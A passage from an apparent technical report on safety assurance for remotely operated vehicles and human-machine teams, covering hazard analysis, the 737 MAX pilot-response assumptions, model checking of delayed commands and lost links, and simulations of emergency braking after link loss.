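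The requirement therefore has to apply to the car. At 10 km/h, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 2.4 metres to stop. The designers could require that a car following guidance at up to 10 km/h stop before touching a pedestrian who steps out three metres ahead, whether the link is working, delayed or lost. Engineers can test this with a dummy on a track. The distances are illustrative, and real ones would have to come from watching how people move around roadworks.

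A different requirement applies if guidance ends halfway. The car must not enter the passage unless it can reach a safe stop without help at every point along the way. Engineers could test this on a 100-metre stretch by cutting the guidance at each metre in turn and repeating the exercise for different layouts of cones, for a total of a few hundred runs.

Some published applications address related problems. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* deals with vehicles that coordinate with one another, and the 2017 paper deals with the architecture of fully automated vehicles. Brettin and colleagues analysed remote driving itself in 2025, using ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. They supported the analysis with data from ordinary traffic and argued that emergency braking after a lost connection is a hazard. In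 STPA terms, it is a control action that is dangerous when provided. An analyst who asks only what happens if the fallback fails would miss this hazard, because the brakes work as designed.

STPA gives no probabilities, so it cannot replace the common-cause calculation. Its results also depend on what the analyst includes in the diagram. A diagram with one car and one operator has no queue, so it would not reveal that a power cut could make hundreds of cars call the same few operators at once.

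### Two decision loops

When a machine gives advice and a person decides, each has its own cycle of observing the situation, making sense of it, deciding and acting. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, look for failures at the points where the two cycles meet. "Left shifting" means moving the analysis earlier in development, when changes are cheaper.

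The method has five steps. Analysts draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side, mark every point where one passes something to the other, and apply a general list of failures to each point. They then adapt the list to the application and trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

For information passing from machine to person, the general list includes six questions about the machine. How often is its output acceptable? Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? Does the same input always give the same output? Does a small change in input cause a large change in output? How does the machine handle and report uncertainty? Does its performance decline gradually near the edge of its design domain? Another question is whether the person intends to use the output as the designer expected.

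The question about small changes applies when an unsteady network moves the car in and out of its domain. Larwood and colleagues mention one fix, hysteresis, which uses a different threshold in each direction. The car might stop accepting guidance when latency reaches 250 milliseconds and resume only when latency falls below 200.

The worked example is an imaginary AI system that recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. It was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, the controller cannot understand the system's recommendation in time. The analysts trace this problem back to two possible causes. The data may be at the edge of what the system can handle, or the recommended sequence may keep changing in response to small changes in the input. They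 also trace the problem forward to its possible effects. The controller might learn to ignore the system, or might follow its advice without understanding it.

These two responses are opposites and would need different remedies. Larwood and colleagues suggest training, clearer displays and monitoring of how often operators accept advice. The diagram does not show which response is more likely, or whether the same controller might ignore the system on a quiet day and follow it blindly on a busy one. To find out, someone would have to test the system with controllers. The paper does not do this and leaves human-factors work to established methods.

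### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings. These pushed the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from either angle-of-attack sensor could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading continued, MCAS acted again five seconds after they used the switches.

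According to the NTSB, Boeing's functional hazard assessment considered the possibility that MCAS would activate when it shouldn't and move the stabiliser as far as the software allowed, and classified this as "major" in normal flight. The FAA's probability limit for a catastrophic failure condition is 10,000 times stricter than for a major one, and no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition. If Boeing had classified the condition as catastrophic, a design that depended on one sensor would have been hard to justify.

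The lower classification relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise the movement and counter it at once with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would identify a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure, which includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them across all its models.

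Boeing also tested the hazard with pilots in an engineering simulator. The engineers moved the simulated stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt heavier forces on the control column. Boeing told the NTSB that the test assessed how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. The engineers therefore did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading or the warnings it would set off.

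On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column began to shake, warning of an approaching stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered this, and MCAS acted again. They briefly extended the flaps, but after they retracted them MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few inputs, and all 189 people on board died.

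A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. They also had a shaking column and conflicting instruments, and several MCAS inputs passed before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain switched off the trim motor, switched it on again, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. The crew trimmed with the manual wheel for the rest of the flight. Boeing had assumed that crews would respond immediately, but even this crew, which recovered, did not.

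After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the symptoms of a false reading and told pilots to leave the motor switched off for the rest of the flight. Writing down the correct procedure was not enough to prevent another crash four months later. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read about 59 degrees higher than the right. The flight data suggest that the crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the column. The data also suggest that the motor was on again about 32 seconds before impact. The crew made two brief nose-up inputs, MCAS activated five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

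In fault-tree terms, the pilots were the fallback. Boeing treated their response as independent of whatever had caused the stabiliser to move, but a false sensor reading both triggered MCAS and set off misleading warnings that made it harder for the pilots to respond. This is the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of a link and a fallback that share a computer, except that inspecting the hardware can't show how a pilot will respond.

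A better analysis would have identified a false angle-of-attack reading, and every alert it causes, as a case to fly in the simulator, but it could not have predicted what the crews would do there. *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a review for the FAA (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), found no valid method or data source that reliably predicts how pilots will behave in real operations. The NTSB cites a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry that had already found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

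The NTSB (2019) made seven recommendations to the FAA and asked for a response within 90 days. It said the FAA should require Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking all possible alerts into account, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The FAA should require the same of the makers of other US-certified airliners and tell foreign regulators about the problem. It should also develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots and write those methods into its rules. Finally, it should set standards for cockpit tools that show pilots which action comes first when several alerts occur at once, and then require such tools.

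### How quickly pilots respond

In the assumptions, "immediate" means within a specific number of seconds. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, a trade body, explains where the number came from. FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before correcting a fault, allowing one second to recognise it and one to three seconds to react. An international review of the MAX's certification found that manufacturers seemed to have turned this into a design assumption that an airline pilot will respond correctly within four seconds. Unlike an airline pilot, a test pilot knows which fault is coming. The review found no studies that supported the figures for ordinary flights.

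On the Ethiopian flight, the first MCAS input lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to counter it about three seconds after it ended. He therefore responded about 12 seconds after the input began, three times the assumed limit. The measurements and estimates that Cardosi and colleagues collected suggest that this response was not unusually slow.

| Situation | Response time |
|---|---|
| Alert that demands immediate action, from simulator studies in the early 1980s | 8 to 11 seconds allowed to detect it, decide and begin to act |
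| Instruction to avoid another aircraft, in an early simulator study | 1 to 7 seconds |
| The same kind of instruction, after 40 seconds' warning of the conflict | Less than 2 seconds on average |
| Automation unexpectedly levels the aircraft during a descent | 18 seconds on average for the 7 of 16 pilots who worked out what was happening |
| Bird strike that disables both engines | 35 seconds, the NTSB's estimate for the aircraft that landed on the Hudson River |

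Four seconds is therefore reasonable for an expected event with one clear response, but much too short for a confusing one. Even the longer times may be too short, since Cardosi and colleagues regard simulator performance as the best case. Adding a few seconds to the standard figure wouldn't solve the problem, because response time depends on the fault, the other alerts and how surprised the pilot is. In the study of the unexpected levelling-off, every pilot responded correctly when the display highlighted the conflict between their input and the automation. Improving the display may therefore do more for safety than refining the response time assumed in the analysis.

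In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress required manufacturers of new or modified airliners to show that they used realistic assumptions about how quickly pilots respond. Under the provision, now in *Title 49 Transportation* of the US Code, manufacturers must base these assumptions on test data, analysis or another technical method, and take account of the scientific consensus. The requirement begins only when the FAA has issued certain regulations. Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the agency was aiming to publish revised guidance on reaction times by the end of 2025. The human-factors entries in the FAA's March 2026 issues list cover voice checklists, glare, touch screens and sensor heating, but not response times.

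The Act also covers designs that change after the safety analysis. Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds during development. In 2016 its pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator, and the classification stayed the same. The FAA's *N 8110.120*, a notice on disclosing safety-critical information, reproduces a requirement that applicants report any change in design or analysis that would materially alter what they have submitted. The requirement gives the FAA a chance to question earlier assumptions when the system has changed.

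Industry has accepted much of the criticism. GAMA recommends that manufacturers document and validate their assumptions about crews, including the effects of surprise and of all the alerts that a failure sets off. GAMA's later report, *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), covers how to anticipate crew errors. However, GAMA wants industry to develop the validation methods and the FAA perhaps to refer to them later, whereas the NTSB had asked the FAA to develop them with industry's help. Manufacturers know their cockpits best, but they also benefit when a hazard gets a lower classification, so GAMA's arrangement will work only if the FAA is prepared to reject a weak method.

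### Who should sit in the simulator

Even a realistic test can mislead if its participants don't represent the people who will use the system. Werfelman (2023) describes a small study in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to unreliable airspeed readings. Cardosi and colleagues give a general reason: experts process information differently from novices and use different strategies to diagnose a problem.

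The 2020 Act required the FAA to ensure that operational evaluations of new airliners include pilots with varying levels of experience from the domestic and foreign airlines expected to fly them. FAA staff whom Cardosi and colleagues interviewed welcomed the airline pilots, but several had doubts about foreign ones. The FAA does not control their training, and differences in language and culture make it harder to interpret a poor result. One study found that pilots working in a second language took longer to respond to malfunctions because they struggled with technical words in the handbook.

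These difficulties are real but are a weak reason to leave such pilots out. Both MAX crashes involved airlines from outside the United States. If some of the pilots who will fly an aircraft need longer to understand its handbook, the manufacturer needs to know that before certification. Testing a more uniform group makes the results more consistent by removing some of the variation that the test should reveal.

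The most detailed advice so far is voluntary. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) recommends three to five crews, including the certification authority's. Some pilots should have close to the minimum hours for the aircraft and others more than 3,000. They should come from at least two or three geographical, cultural or language backgrounds where feasible. Test pilots who helped to develop the design or the test scenarios should not be subjects. Training beforehand should not emphasize one failure so much that the crews expect it.

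The advice about whom to choose is good, but three to five crews is a small sample. If one crew in five would misread a particular combination of alerts, a test with three crews would have about an even chance of missing the problem, and a test with five would miss it about a third of the time. A manufacturer could run more crews on the few cases where the hazard analysis depends most on a correct crew response.

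With so few crews, the result also depends heavily on how the evaluators treat a single failure. Cardosi and colleagues write that when one crew fails in the FAA evaluations that determine how much training pilots need, the cause may be an individual pilot, the way the two worked together, poor preparation or the aircraft itself. Evaluators have sometimes had to decide whether to discount a pilot as an outlier, and in the past they relied on expert judgement alone and did not record their reasons. Cardosi and colleagues want the FAA to write down how it makes such decisions, so that a later evaluator can check whether the discounted pilot had found a fault in the design.

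## Formal proof with models of people, machines and links

A proof about a mathematical model covers every sequence of events the model allows, including ones nobody thought to test, whereas a simulator test with five crews shows only what those crews did.

Model checking produces such proofs automatically. Engineers describe each part of the system as a state machine, which lists the part's possible states and the moves between them. For a remotely operated car, the parts would be the operator's task, the car, the link and the surroundings. The software starts from the initial state and follows every permitted move until it has visited every combination of states the system can reach. If it reaches a forbidden combination, it prints the steps that led there, called a counterexample. If it finishes without reaching one, the property holds for the model. *Survey of Human Models for Verification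 of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) contrasts this with simulation, which tests only chosen scenarios.

### A delayed command

Suppose a car at the roadworks is waiting for an operator's permission to move. It starts when it receives "proceed" and stops when it receives "stop". The car is either stopped or moving, and the path is either clear or has a pedestrian in it. Each of the two messages is unsent, in transit, delivered or lost. That makes 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The safety property is

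G ¬(car moving ∧ pedestrian in path),

where G means "at every moment of every possible run", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The search would find this violation:

| Step | Event | "Proceed" | "Stop" | Car | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator sees a clear path and sends "proceed", which the link delays | In transit | Unsent | Stopped | Clear |
| 2 | A pedestrian steps into the path | In transit | Unsent | Stopped | Pedestrian |
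| 3 | The operator sends "stop" | In transit | In transit | Stopped | Pedestrian |
| 4 | The link loses "stop" | In transit | Lost | Stopped | Pedestrian |
| 5 | The old "proceed" arrives | Delivered | Lost | Moving | Pedestrian |

The operator and the car both behave as intended. The search would also find a shorter counterexample that skips steps 3 and 4, because the old "proceed" can arrive before the operator has time to send anything. Delivering "stop" more reliably would therefore not fix the design.

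In a better design, the car's permission to move expires. The car stamps each video frame with the time on its own clock. While the operator holds down a button, the console sends numbered "proceed" commands several times a second, each carrying the stamp of the newest frame on the screen. A command allows the car to move only until one second after the camera captured that frame. The car then brakes unless it has received a command with a newer stamp. It also ignores any command with a lower number than one it has already received.

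The designers need three assumptions to prove the safety property: pedestrians come into view at least two seconds before they reach the path and stay in view until they leave it; the operator releases the button the moment a pedestrian appears on the screen; and the car can brake to a halt in half a second. The last "proceed" then carries a frame from before the pedestrian came into view, so it expires within a second of that moment. The car stops half a second later, at least half a second before the pedestrian reaches the path. This holds no matter which messages the link loses, delays or repeats.

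The numbers handle the case in which an older but unexpired "proceed" arrives after "stop". They would not have prevented the failure in the table, because the car never received the "stop".

The proof fails if an assumption is wrong. It would not hold for the worker in the earlier example, who could reach the path in 1.3 seconds, or for an operator who takes a second to release the button. The designers could allow for this slower operator by making commands expire after less than half a second. But with a latency of 300 milliseconds each way, the highest average that companies gave Senator Markey, a frame is already 0.6 seconds old when the command based on it reaches the car. The car would never move because every command would have expired by the time it arrived.

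A car that never moves satisfies the safety property. Designers therefore also need a progress property, which requires that something good eventually happens, such as the car getting through the roadworks. Commands that expire cannot guarantee progress, since the link might lose every one. To prove progress, the designers would have to assume that the link eventually delivers enough fresh commands, but they don't control the network. The model also treats a stopped car as safe, which is wrong if it stops in a live lane.

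### Why the system needs a safe default

The car and the operator cannot solve the problem by confirming each other's messages. The two generals problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978, shows why. Two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They have no prior plan and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack without being sure that the other will too.

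General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn. A cannot know that it arrived unless B acknowledges it. B cannot know that the acknowledgement arrived unless A acknowledges that in turn, and so on.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, prove that no number of delivered messages is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack. If no message arrives, B does not know about the plan, so they cannot attack together. Now suppose that *k* delivered messages are not enough but *k* + 1 are. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the receiver must attack even if it did not arrive. Then *k* messages would be enough, which contradicts the assumption.

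Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The generals need common knowledge of the attack, but each delivered message adds at most one level of this knowledge. According to *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, if messages may take any length of time, a message's arrival can never become common knowledge, so unlimited delay alone prevents a guaranteed joint attack.

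The same limit applies to a handover in which the operator must start steering exactly when the automation stops. Whatever messages they exchange over a link that may fail, both or neither could end up steering. Designers can make this less likely by sending several copies of each message, though a tunnel may block them all.

*Common knowledge revisited* states the theorem that nothing can become common knowledge over an unreliable link unless it would also be common knowledge without any communication. Rules that everyone learned beforehand meet this condition, so they offer a way around the limit. If the generals had agreed to attack at dawn before they parted, they would not have needed a messenger.

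A safe default is a rule of this kind. The car stops when its permission expires, and the operator knows in advance that it will. The lost-link procedures that ICAO requires for remotely piloted aircraft work the same way, since controllers know beforehand what the aircraft will do. However, the operator can know the rule without knowing when the car has started to follow it. If only the commands fail to get through, the operator may still be trying to steer while the car is stopping. The fallback therefore has to be safe whatever the operator believes.

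### Robustness as a set of failures

An assessor who receives a proof needs to know which failures it covers. Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020) show how to calculate this in *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*. Let *M* be the machine, *E* its expected environment, including its users and network, and *P* the property it must satisfy. Model checking normally tests whether *M* satisfies *P* in *E*. Zhang and colleagues instead calculate the machine's robustness, Δ(*M*, *E*, *P*), which they define as the largest set of deviations under which *P* still holds. A deviation is a sequence of actions that *M* permits but *E* would not produce.

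To calculate it, their software first finds *W*, the largest set of environment behaviours under which the machine satisfies *P*. It then removes the expected behaviours:

Δ(*M*, *E*, *P*) = {behaviours in *W* that are not in *E*}.

This set may be infinite, so the software groups deviations that depart from normal behaviour at the same state and with the same action. It reports the shortest example from each group.

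Zhang and colleagues applied the method to operator errors on a machine like the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients fatal overdoses. They took the models of the machine and its operator from Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012). The machine can fire an electron beam or an X-ray beam. The X-ray beam uses about 100 times the current of the electron beam and needs a device called a spreader to weaken it. The operator presses X or E to choose a beam, Enter to confirm and B to fire. The safety property is that the machine never fires X-rays with the spreader out of place.

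The property holds if the operator follows the procedure. But an operator who presses X by mistake might go back with the Up key, choose E, confirm, and press B to fire. The machine may still be switching beams at that point, and it then delivers X-rays without the spreader. In a redesigned version, B works only after the switch is complete. The analysis software took less than a second to find three classes of operator deviation that only the new design tolerates, and it found none that only the old design tolerates.

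The same method works for network failures. Zhang and colleagues compared a naive protocol, which assumes a perfect link, with the alternating-bit protocol. In the latter, the sender labels each message 0 or 1 and repeats it until it receives an acknowledgement with the same label. The alternating-bit protocol tolerated 107 classes of deviation:

| Fault in the link | Classes tolerated |
|---|---|
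| Lost message or acknowledgement | 45 |
| Duplicated message or acknowledgement | 32 |
| Corrupted label | 16 |
| Duplicated, with a corrupted label | 6 |
| Not explained by the researchers' list of faults | 8 |

In the last eight classes, the sender receives an acknowledgement that the receiver never sent. Nobody had known that the protocol could tolerate this.

The naive protocol tolerated four classes, all involving corrupted labels, although the researchers had expected it to tolerate none. The calculation was correct, but their property was too weak. It required only that inputs and outputs alternate, and did not require the label that arrived to be the one the sender had sent.

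One safeguard is to derive the properties from a hazard analysis. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) does this for a robot that helps people get dressed. It also notes that an earlier set of requirement patterns for mobile robots did not explicitly include the human team member.

The definition gives a certification authority a list of the failures a design tolerates, in place of a general claim of robustness. For the car at the roadworks, the list would include a late "proceed" if commands expire, but not under the original design. Such lists cannot always rank two designs, since each may tolerate failures that the other does not. The method also covers only safety properties. Zhang and colleagues have yet to extend it to progress, which may fail because a person or network does not do something expected.

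### Misunderstandings between people

People can mishear a message even when the communication link works perfectly. An analysis of more than 12,000 air traffic incident reports found problems with the transfer of information in 73% of them. Bolton (2015) cites this figure in *Model Checking Human–Human Communication Protocols Using Task Models and Miscommunication Generation*, which presents a method for checking whether a spoken procedure still works when such errors occur.

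The analyst describes the procedure as a task model, which divides each person's job into activities and actions. Software translates the model into state machines and adds an alternative version of every spoken exchange, in which the speaker may say any possible value and each listener may hear any possible value. The analyst therefore doesn't have to guess who will mishear what. A counter limits the number of miscommunications in a run.

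In Bolton's example, an air traffic controller gives a new heading to two pilots, one flying and one monitoring. The property to verify is that when they finish, the heading set in the cockpit is the one the controller intended. Bolton found a failure in the original procedure and redesigned it twice.

| Procedure | Miscommunications it always survives | How it can fail with one more |
|---|---|---|
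| 1. The monitoring pilot reads the heading back to the controller. The flying pilot dials it, and the monitoring pilot reads the dial aloud. | 0 | The flying pilot mishears the controller, but the monitoring pilot hears correctly |
| 2. The flying pilot dials the heading first. If it differs from what the monitoring pilot heard, they ask the controller to repeat it. Otherwise they read it back. | 1 | Both pilots hear the same wrong heading, and the controller mishears their readback as correct |
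| 3. The pilots settle any disagreement between themselves and read the heading back. The controller then repeats the intended heading. | 2 | The same two errors occur, and both pilots mishear the controller's repetition too |

In the first failure, the monitoring pilot hears the correct heading and reads it back, which satisfies the controller. The flying pilot has misheard the heading and dials the wrong one. The monitoring pilot then reads the dial aloud, and it matches what the flying pilot heard. The procedure never requires the monitoring pilot to compare the dial with the heading they heard from the controller.

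Surviving any two miscommunications does not make failure improbable, because a noisy radio or a pair of similar-sounding headings could cause three in a row. Bolton's model treats every mishearing as equally possible, though Bolton suggests later versions could leave out unlikely ones. Extra readbacks also take up time on a busy frequency.

Bolton's fitted curves imply that each additional miscommunication also multiplies the number of states to check by about five to eight. All of these checks took a few seconds, but the models had only three people and four possible headings. A larger team would need a new check, because model checking gives a guarantee only for a specific number of participants. *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* (2026) explains that proving a result for any number requires induction, a different kind of proof. A check with one operator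 and three cars would therefore give no guarantee for Waymo's ratio of one operator to 43 cars.

The method also cannot yet represent a message that never arrives. A designer could use it to check whether an operator and a car's passenger might misunderstand each other, but would need a different model to analyze a broken link.

### Faults inside an agent

*Combining fault injection and model checking to verify fault tolerance* (Ezekiel and Lomuscio, 2009) models both a link that drops messages and an agent that malfunctions. Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see what follows. The paper's software takes a model of a correctly working system and automatically adds faults to one of its agents. A fault can invert a value, freeze it or set it at random. An extra component in the model controls when the fault occurs, and the model checker tries every possible timing.

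They distinguish several degrees of fault tolerance. Let *φ* be the property the system should have. The strictest requirement is that *φ* always holds, despite the fault. Two weaker ones concern recovery:

- AG(fault → EF *φ*): after any fault, there is at least one possible future in which *φ* holds at some point.
- AG(fault → AF *φ*): after any fault, *φ* holds at some point in every possible future.

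When a company says that its system recovers, an assessor should ask which of these it means, because a system that recovers only by luck would satisfy the first.

Ezekiel and Lomuscio tested a simple protocol in which a sender repeats one bit of data until it receives an acknowledgement. They checked whether the sender, once it has the acknowledgement, knows that the receiver knows the bit. This property held even though the link could drop messages in either direction. When they injected a fault that makes the receiver acknowledge a bit it has not received, the property and both recovery requirements failed. The sender stops transmitting after the false acknowledgement, so nothing corrects the error.

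The equivalent in remote driving would be a console that displays "stop received" when the car has received nothing. The console would no longer resend the command, and the operator would have no reason to try again. A protocol that handles every lost message can therefore still fail because of one faulty agent.

### A software copilot

Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, applied formal proof to a larger system, a software copilot for short passenger flights in cities. Tall buildings can make GPS unreliable. The copilot compares the GPS position with those from a laser scanner and an inertial sensor, which tracks the aircraft's motion. If GPS disagrees with both, the copilot alerts the pilot and recommends another sensor. The pilot makes the final decision.

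The researchers listed requirements for each member of the team. They then proved that if the pilot and the copilot both met their requirements, the team would have nine desired properties. One is that the aircraft does not change sensors if the pilot disagrees with the alert. Another is that an unreliable sensor stays in use only if the pilot has disagreed, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available a moment earlier.

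The proof depends on the assumption that the pilot responds to every alert. The researchers called this one of the pilot's "requirements", using quotation marks because nobody can impose a requirement on a person the way they can on software.

They also had to show that the actual copilot software met its requirements. They translated its rules automatically into the language of a model checker and ran 50 queries on two scenarios, an unreliable sensor and an aborted landing. This work and flight simulation together uncovered nine errors. Five were in the copilot's design, two in the translation, one in the copilot's written requirements and one in the timing assumed for the pilot. The copilot could recommend a new sensor without checking that it was reliable. It also missed the pilot's choice of landing site after an aborted landing, and could push the throttle setting above its maximum.

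In one translation error, the translator gave some variables the wrong type, so the model checker passed properties that should have failed. The researchers noticed because the proofs came back immediately. Analysts can guard against this by including a property they know to be false. Bolton took a related precaution by checking that the heading change always finishes, since a procedure that never finishes would also pass a check for wrong final headings.

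The researchers also encountered the delayed-command problem inside a single aircraft. The copilot repeated some commands because it acted again before the previous one had taken effect. They fixed this by storing a copy of each command until it took effect.

The translated software did not match the original team model exactly. For example, it did not represent a recommended sensor, so the researchers checked the closest equivalent of some requirements. The proof about the team therefore does not fully apply to the software that would fly, and the researchers propose to fix this by keeping the two models aligned.

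The 2021 study left the case of an unresponsive pilot to future work. Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) addressed it in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, using an extended version of the copilot. When they introduced a pilot who ignores an alert, two of their properties failed, the requirement that the pilot respond and the rule on when an unreliable sensor may stay in use. The counterexample had two steps. First the sensor becomes unreliable and the pilot doesn't respond, and then the aircraft is still using that sensor although a reliable one was available.

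The new copilot can switch sensors by itself if the pilot does not respond within five seconds and the error is within a safety threshold. This is the kind of safe default that the two generals problem makes necessary. Ganeriwala and colleagues tested the switch in a flight simulator but do not report a new proof that it restores the failed property. The default also creates a new case to check, in which the pilot takes six seconds to decide and disagrees with a switch the copilot has already made.

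### Behaviour outside the model

The main objection to all this work is that a proof covers only the human behaviour in the model. Askarpour (2020), in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, points out that a robot performs a limited set of activities, but nobody can foresee everything a person might do. An analyst who formally modelled the 737 MAX using Boeing's assumptions about pilots could have validly proved that the pilots would survive a false MCAS activation.

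The model needs to include people. Wang and Pinto note that operators can fail too, but traditional safety analysis counts them only as reducing the danger from other failures, which in effect assumes a perfect operator.

Askarpour reviews three ways of modelling people and finds problems with each. Cognitive models simulate memory and reasoning, but they are so detailed that experts have to simplify them heavily before a model checker can handle them. Task models are simpler but normally describe only how people do a job correctly. Probabilistic models can represent varied behaviour but need a lot of data, which may not exist for a given task.

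One approach is to generate human errors automatically, as Bolton does for speech and Zhang and colleagues do for key presses. *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations* (2025) extends this to procedures for checking someone's identity, introducing errors into one person's behaviour and tracing how these errors change what the other participants do. It also includes a pilot study, so the analysis does not rely only on the model.

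Designers can go further and let the modelled operator do anything the controls permit, at any time. If the safety property still holds, the proof requires no theory of human behaviour. The expiring-command design would fail this test, because an operator could keep holding the button with a pedestrian in full view. It would pass only if the car also detected pedestrians and stopped for them itself. The proof would then depend on the car's sensors and brakes instead of the operator's attention, which seems better because engineers can test sensors and brakes far more easily than they can test people in emergencies.

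This approach cannot prove safety for machines that need a competent operator to be safe, such as an airliner whose automation hands control back in flight. It also cannot prove progress, because an unrestricted operator may never answer.

A second response is to assign probabilities to human errors. In probabilistic model checking, each move between states has a probability, and the software calculates the chance of reaching a dangerous state. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes several applications involving people. In a pharmacy study, researchers converted experts' estimates of working conditions into error rates and compared alternative procedures. In another study, they learned patterns of insulin-pump use from clinical data and calculated how each pattern affected patients' glucose. Researchers have also modelled drone operators and users of driver-assistance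 systems.

The results are only as accurate as the probabilities entered into the model. Suppose a pedestrian appears on one in 1,000 trips through the roadworks, and the operator reacts too slowly one time in 100. The dangerous combination then occurs once in 100,000 trips. If a tired operator is too slow one time in ten, it occurs once in 10,000. The software calculates both figures correctly but cannot determine which operator will be on duty. Patients use the insulin pumps every day, which provides data for estimating such probabilities, but operators rarely face emergencies, so there is much less data on how they react.

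A probabilistic model may be more useful for working out how reliable the operator must be to meet a safety target, as in the earlier calculation for airliner crews. If the company could not run enough trials to show that its operators are that reliable, the designers know before building anything that they should rely less on the operators.

Designers can also check the model against what people actually do. A company could replay its control centre's logs through the state machine that represents the operator. If the state machine could not produce a recorded sequence, the model would be incomplete, and the designers could add the sequence and run the proof again. The logs would need to include bad days, since records from a quiet week would not show how operators behave when a power cut sends them hundreds of requests at once. Askarpour recommends that companies and researchers pool their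 logs into a shared dataset for each kind of task. Simulations and physical trials can expose further mismatches.

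## Simulation of lost links and overloaded operators

Engineers can prove that a car always brakes when it loses its link, but not that the driver behind will brake in time. They can simulate that driver thousands of times without hurting anyone. They can also simulate a power cut that makes hundreds of cars call for help at once. The results depend on the engineers' assumptions about people and networks.

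### Braking when the link drops

In a 2025 study, Brettin and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig simulated a remotely driven car that brakes to a standstill as soon as it loses its link, with an ordinary car behind it. They took the starting positions and speeds from uniD, a set of drone recordings of a straight urban road with a 50 km/h limit. Their software searched each frame for vehicles following one another. It discarded pairs with a pedestrian or cyclist alongside or between them, and pairs that had been together for less than a second, which left about 186,000 starting scenes. In each scene, the front car loses its link at the start and brakes at 3.41 m/s², which is firm but well below a car's maximum.

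They used two models of the driver behind. In the sudden-braking model, the driver does nothing for a fixed reaction time and then brakes at 3.41 m/s² until the car stops. The intelligent driver model, mostly used to simulate traffic flow, keeps adjusting the braking to the car's speed and the gap ahead, so the driver may brake more gently. They delayed its response by the same reaction time. They then repeated the runs with the front car braking half as hard. The table gives the share of start scenes that ended in a collision.

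| Reaction time | Firm braking, sudden-braking model | Firm braking, intelligent driver model | Gentler braking, sudden-braking model | Gentler braking, intelligent driver model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 s | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 s | 8% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27% | 47% | 6% | 7% |
| 2.0 s | 49% | 73% | 19% | 35% |
| 2.5 s | 65% | 86% | 37% | 83% |

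A simple calculation explains most of the first column. If two cars travel at the same speed *v* and brake equally hard, but the second starts braking *τ* seconds later, the second needs *v* × *τ* more metres to stop. It hits the first if the gap was shorter than that, which is 21 metres at 50 km/h and 1.5 seconds. The collision rate is therefore roughly the share of scenes in which the driver's time gap to the car ahead was shorter than their reaction time. Braking harder makes little difference if both cars do it. With both at 6.5 m/s² and a reaction time of one second, the intelligent driver model gave a rate of 10% instead of 9%.

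Gentler braking helps because the driver behind can still brake at the full 3.41 m/s². But at 50 km/h it doubles the front car's stopping distance from 28 metres to 57, and nobody is steering while the car stops. The simulation includes nothing for the front car to hit, so its results include the benefit of gentler braking but not the added risk of a collision ahead.

The results for the intelligent driver model need checking. One term in its formula makes the driver brake harder when closing quickly on the car in front. In the original model, this term contains the difference between the two cars' speeds, but the paper describes that quantity as a distance and sets it to 5 metres. This may only be an error in the write-up, but an assessor would have to read the code to find out. Until then, the sudden-braking results are safer to rely on.

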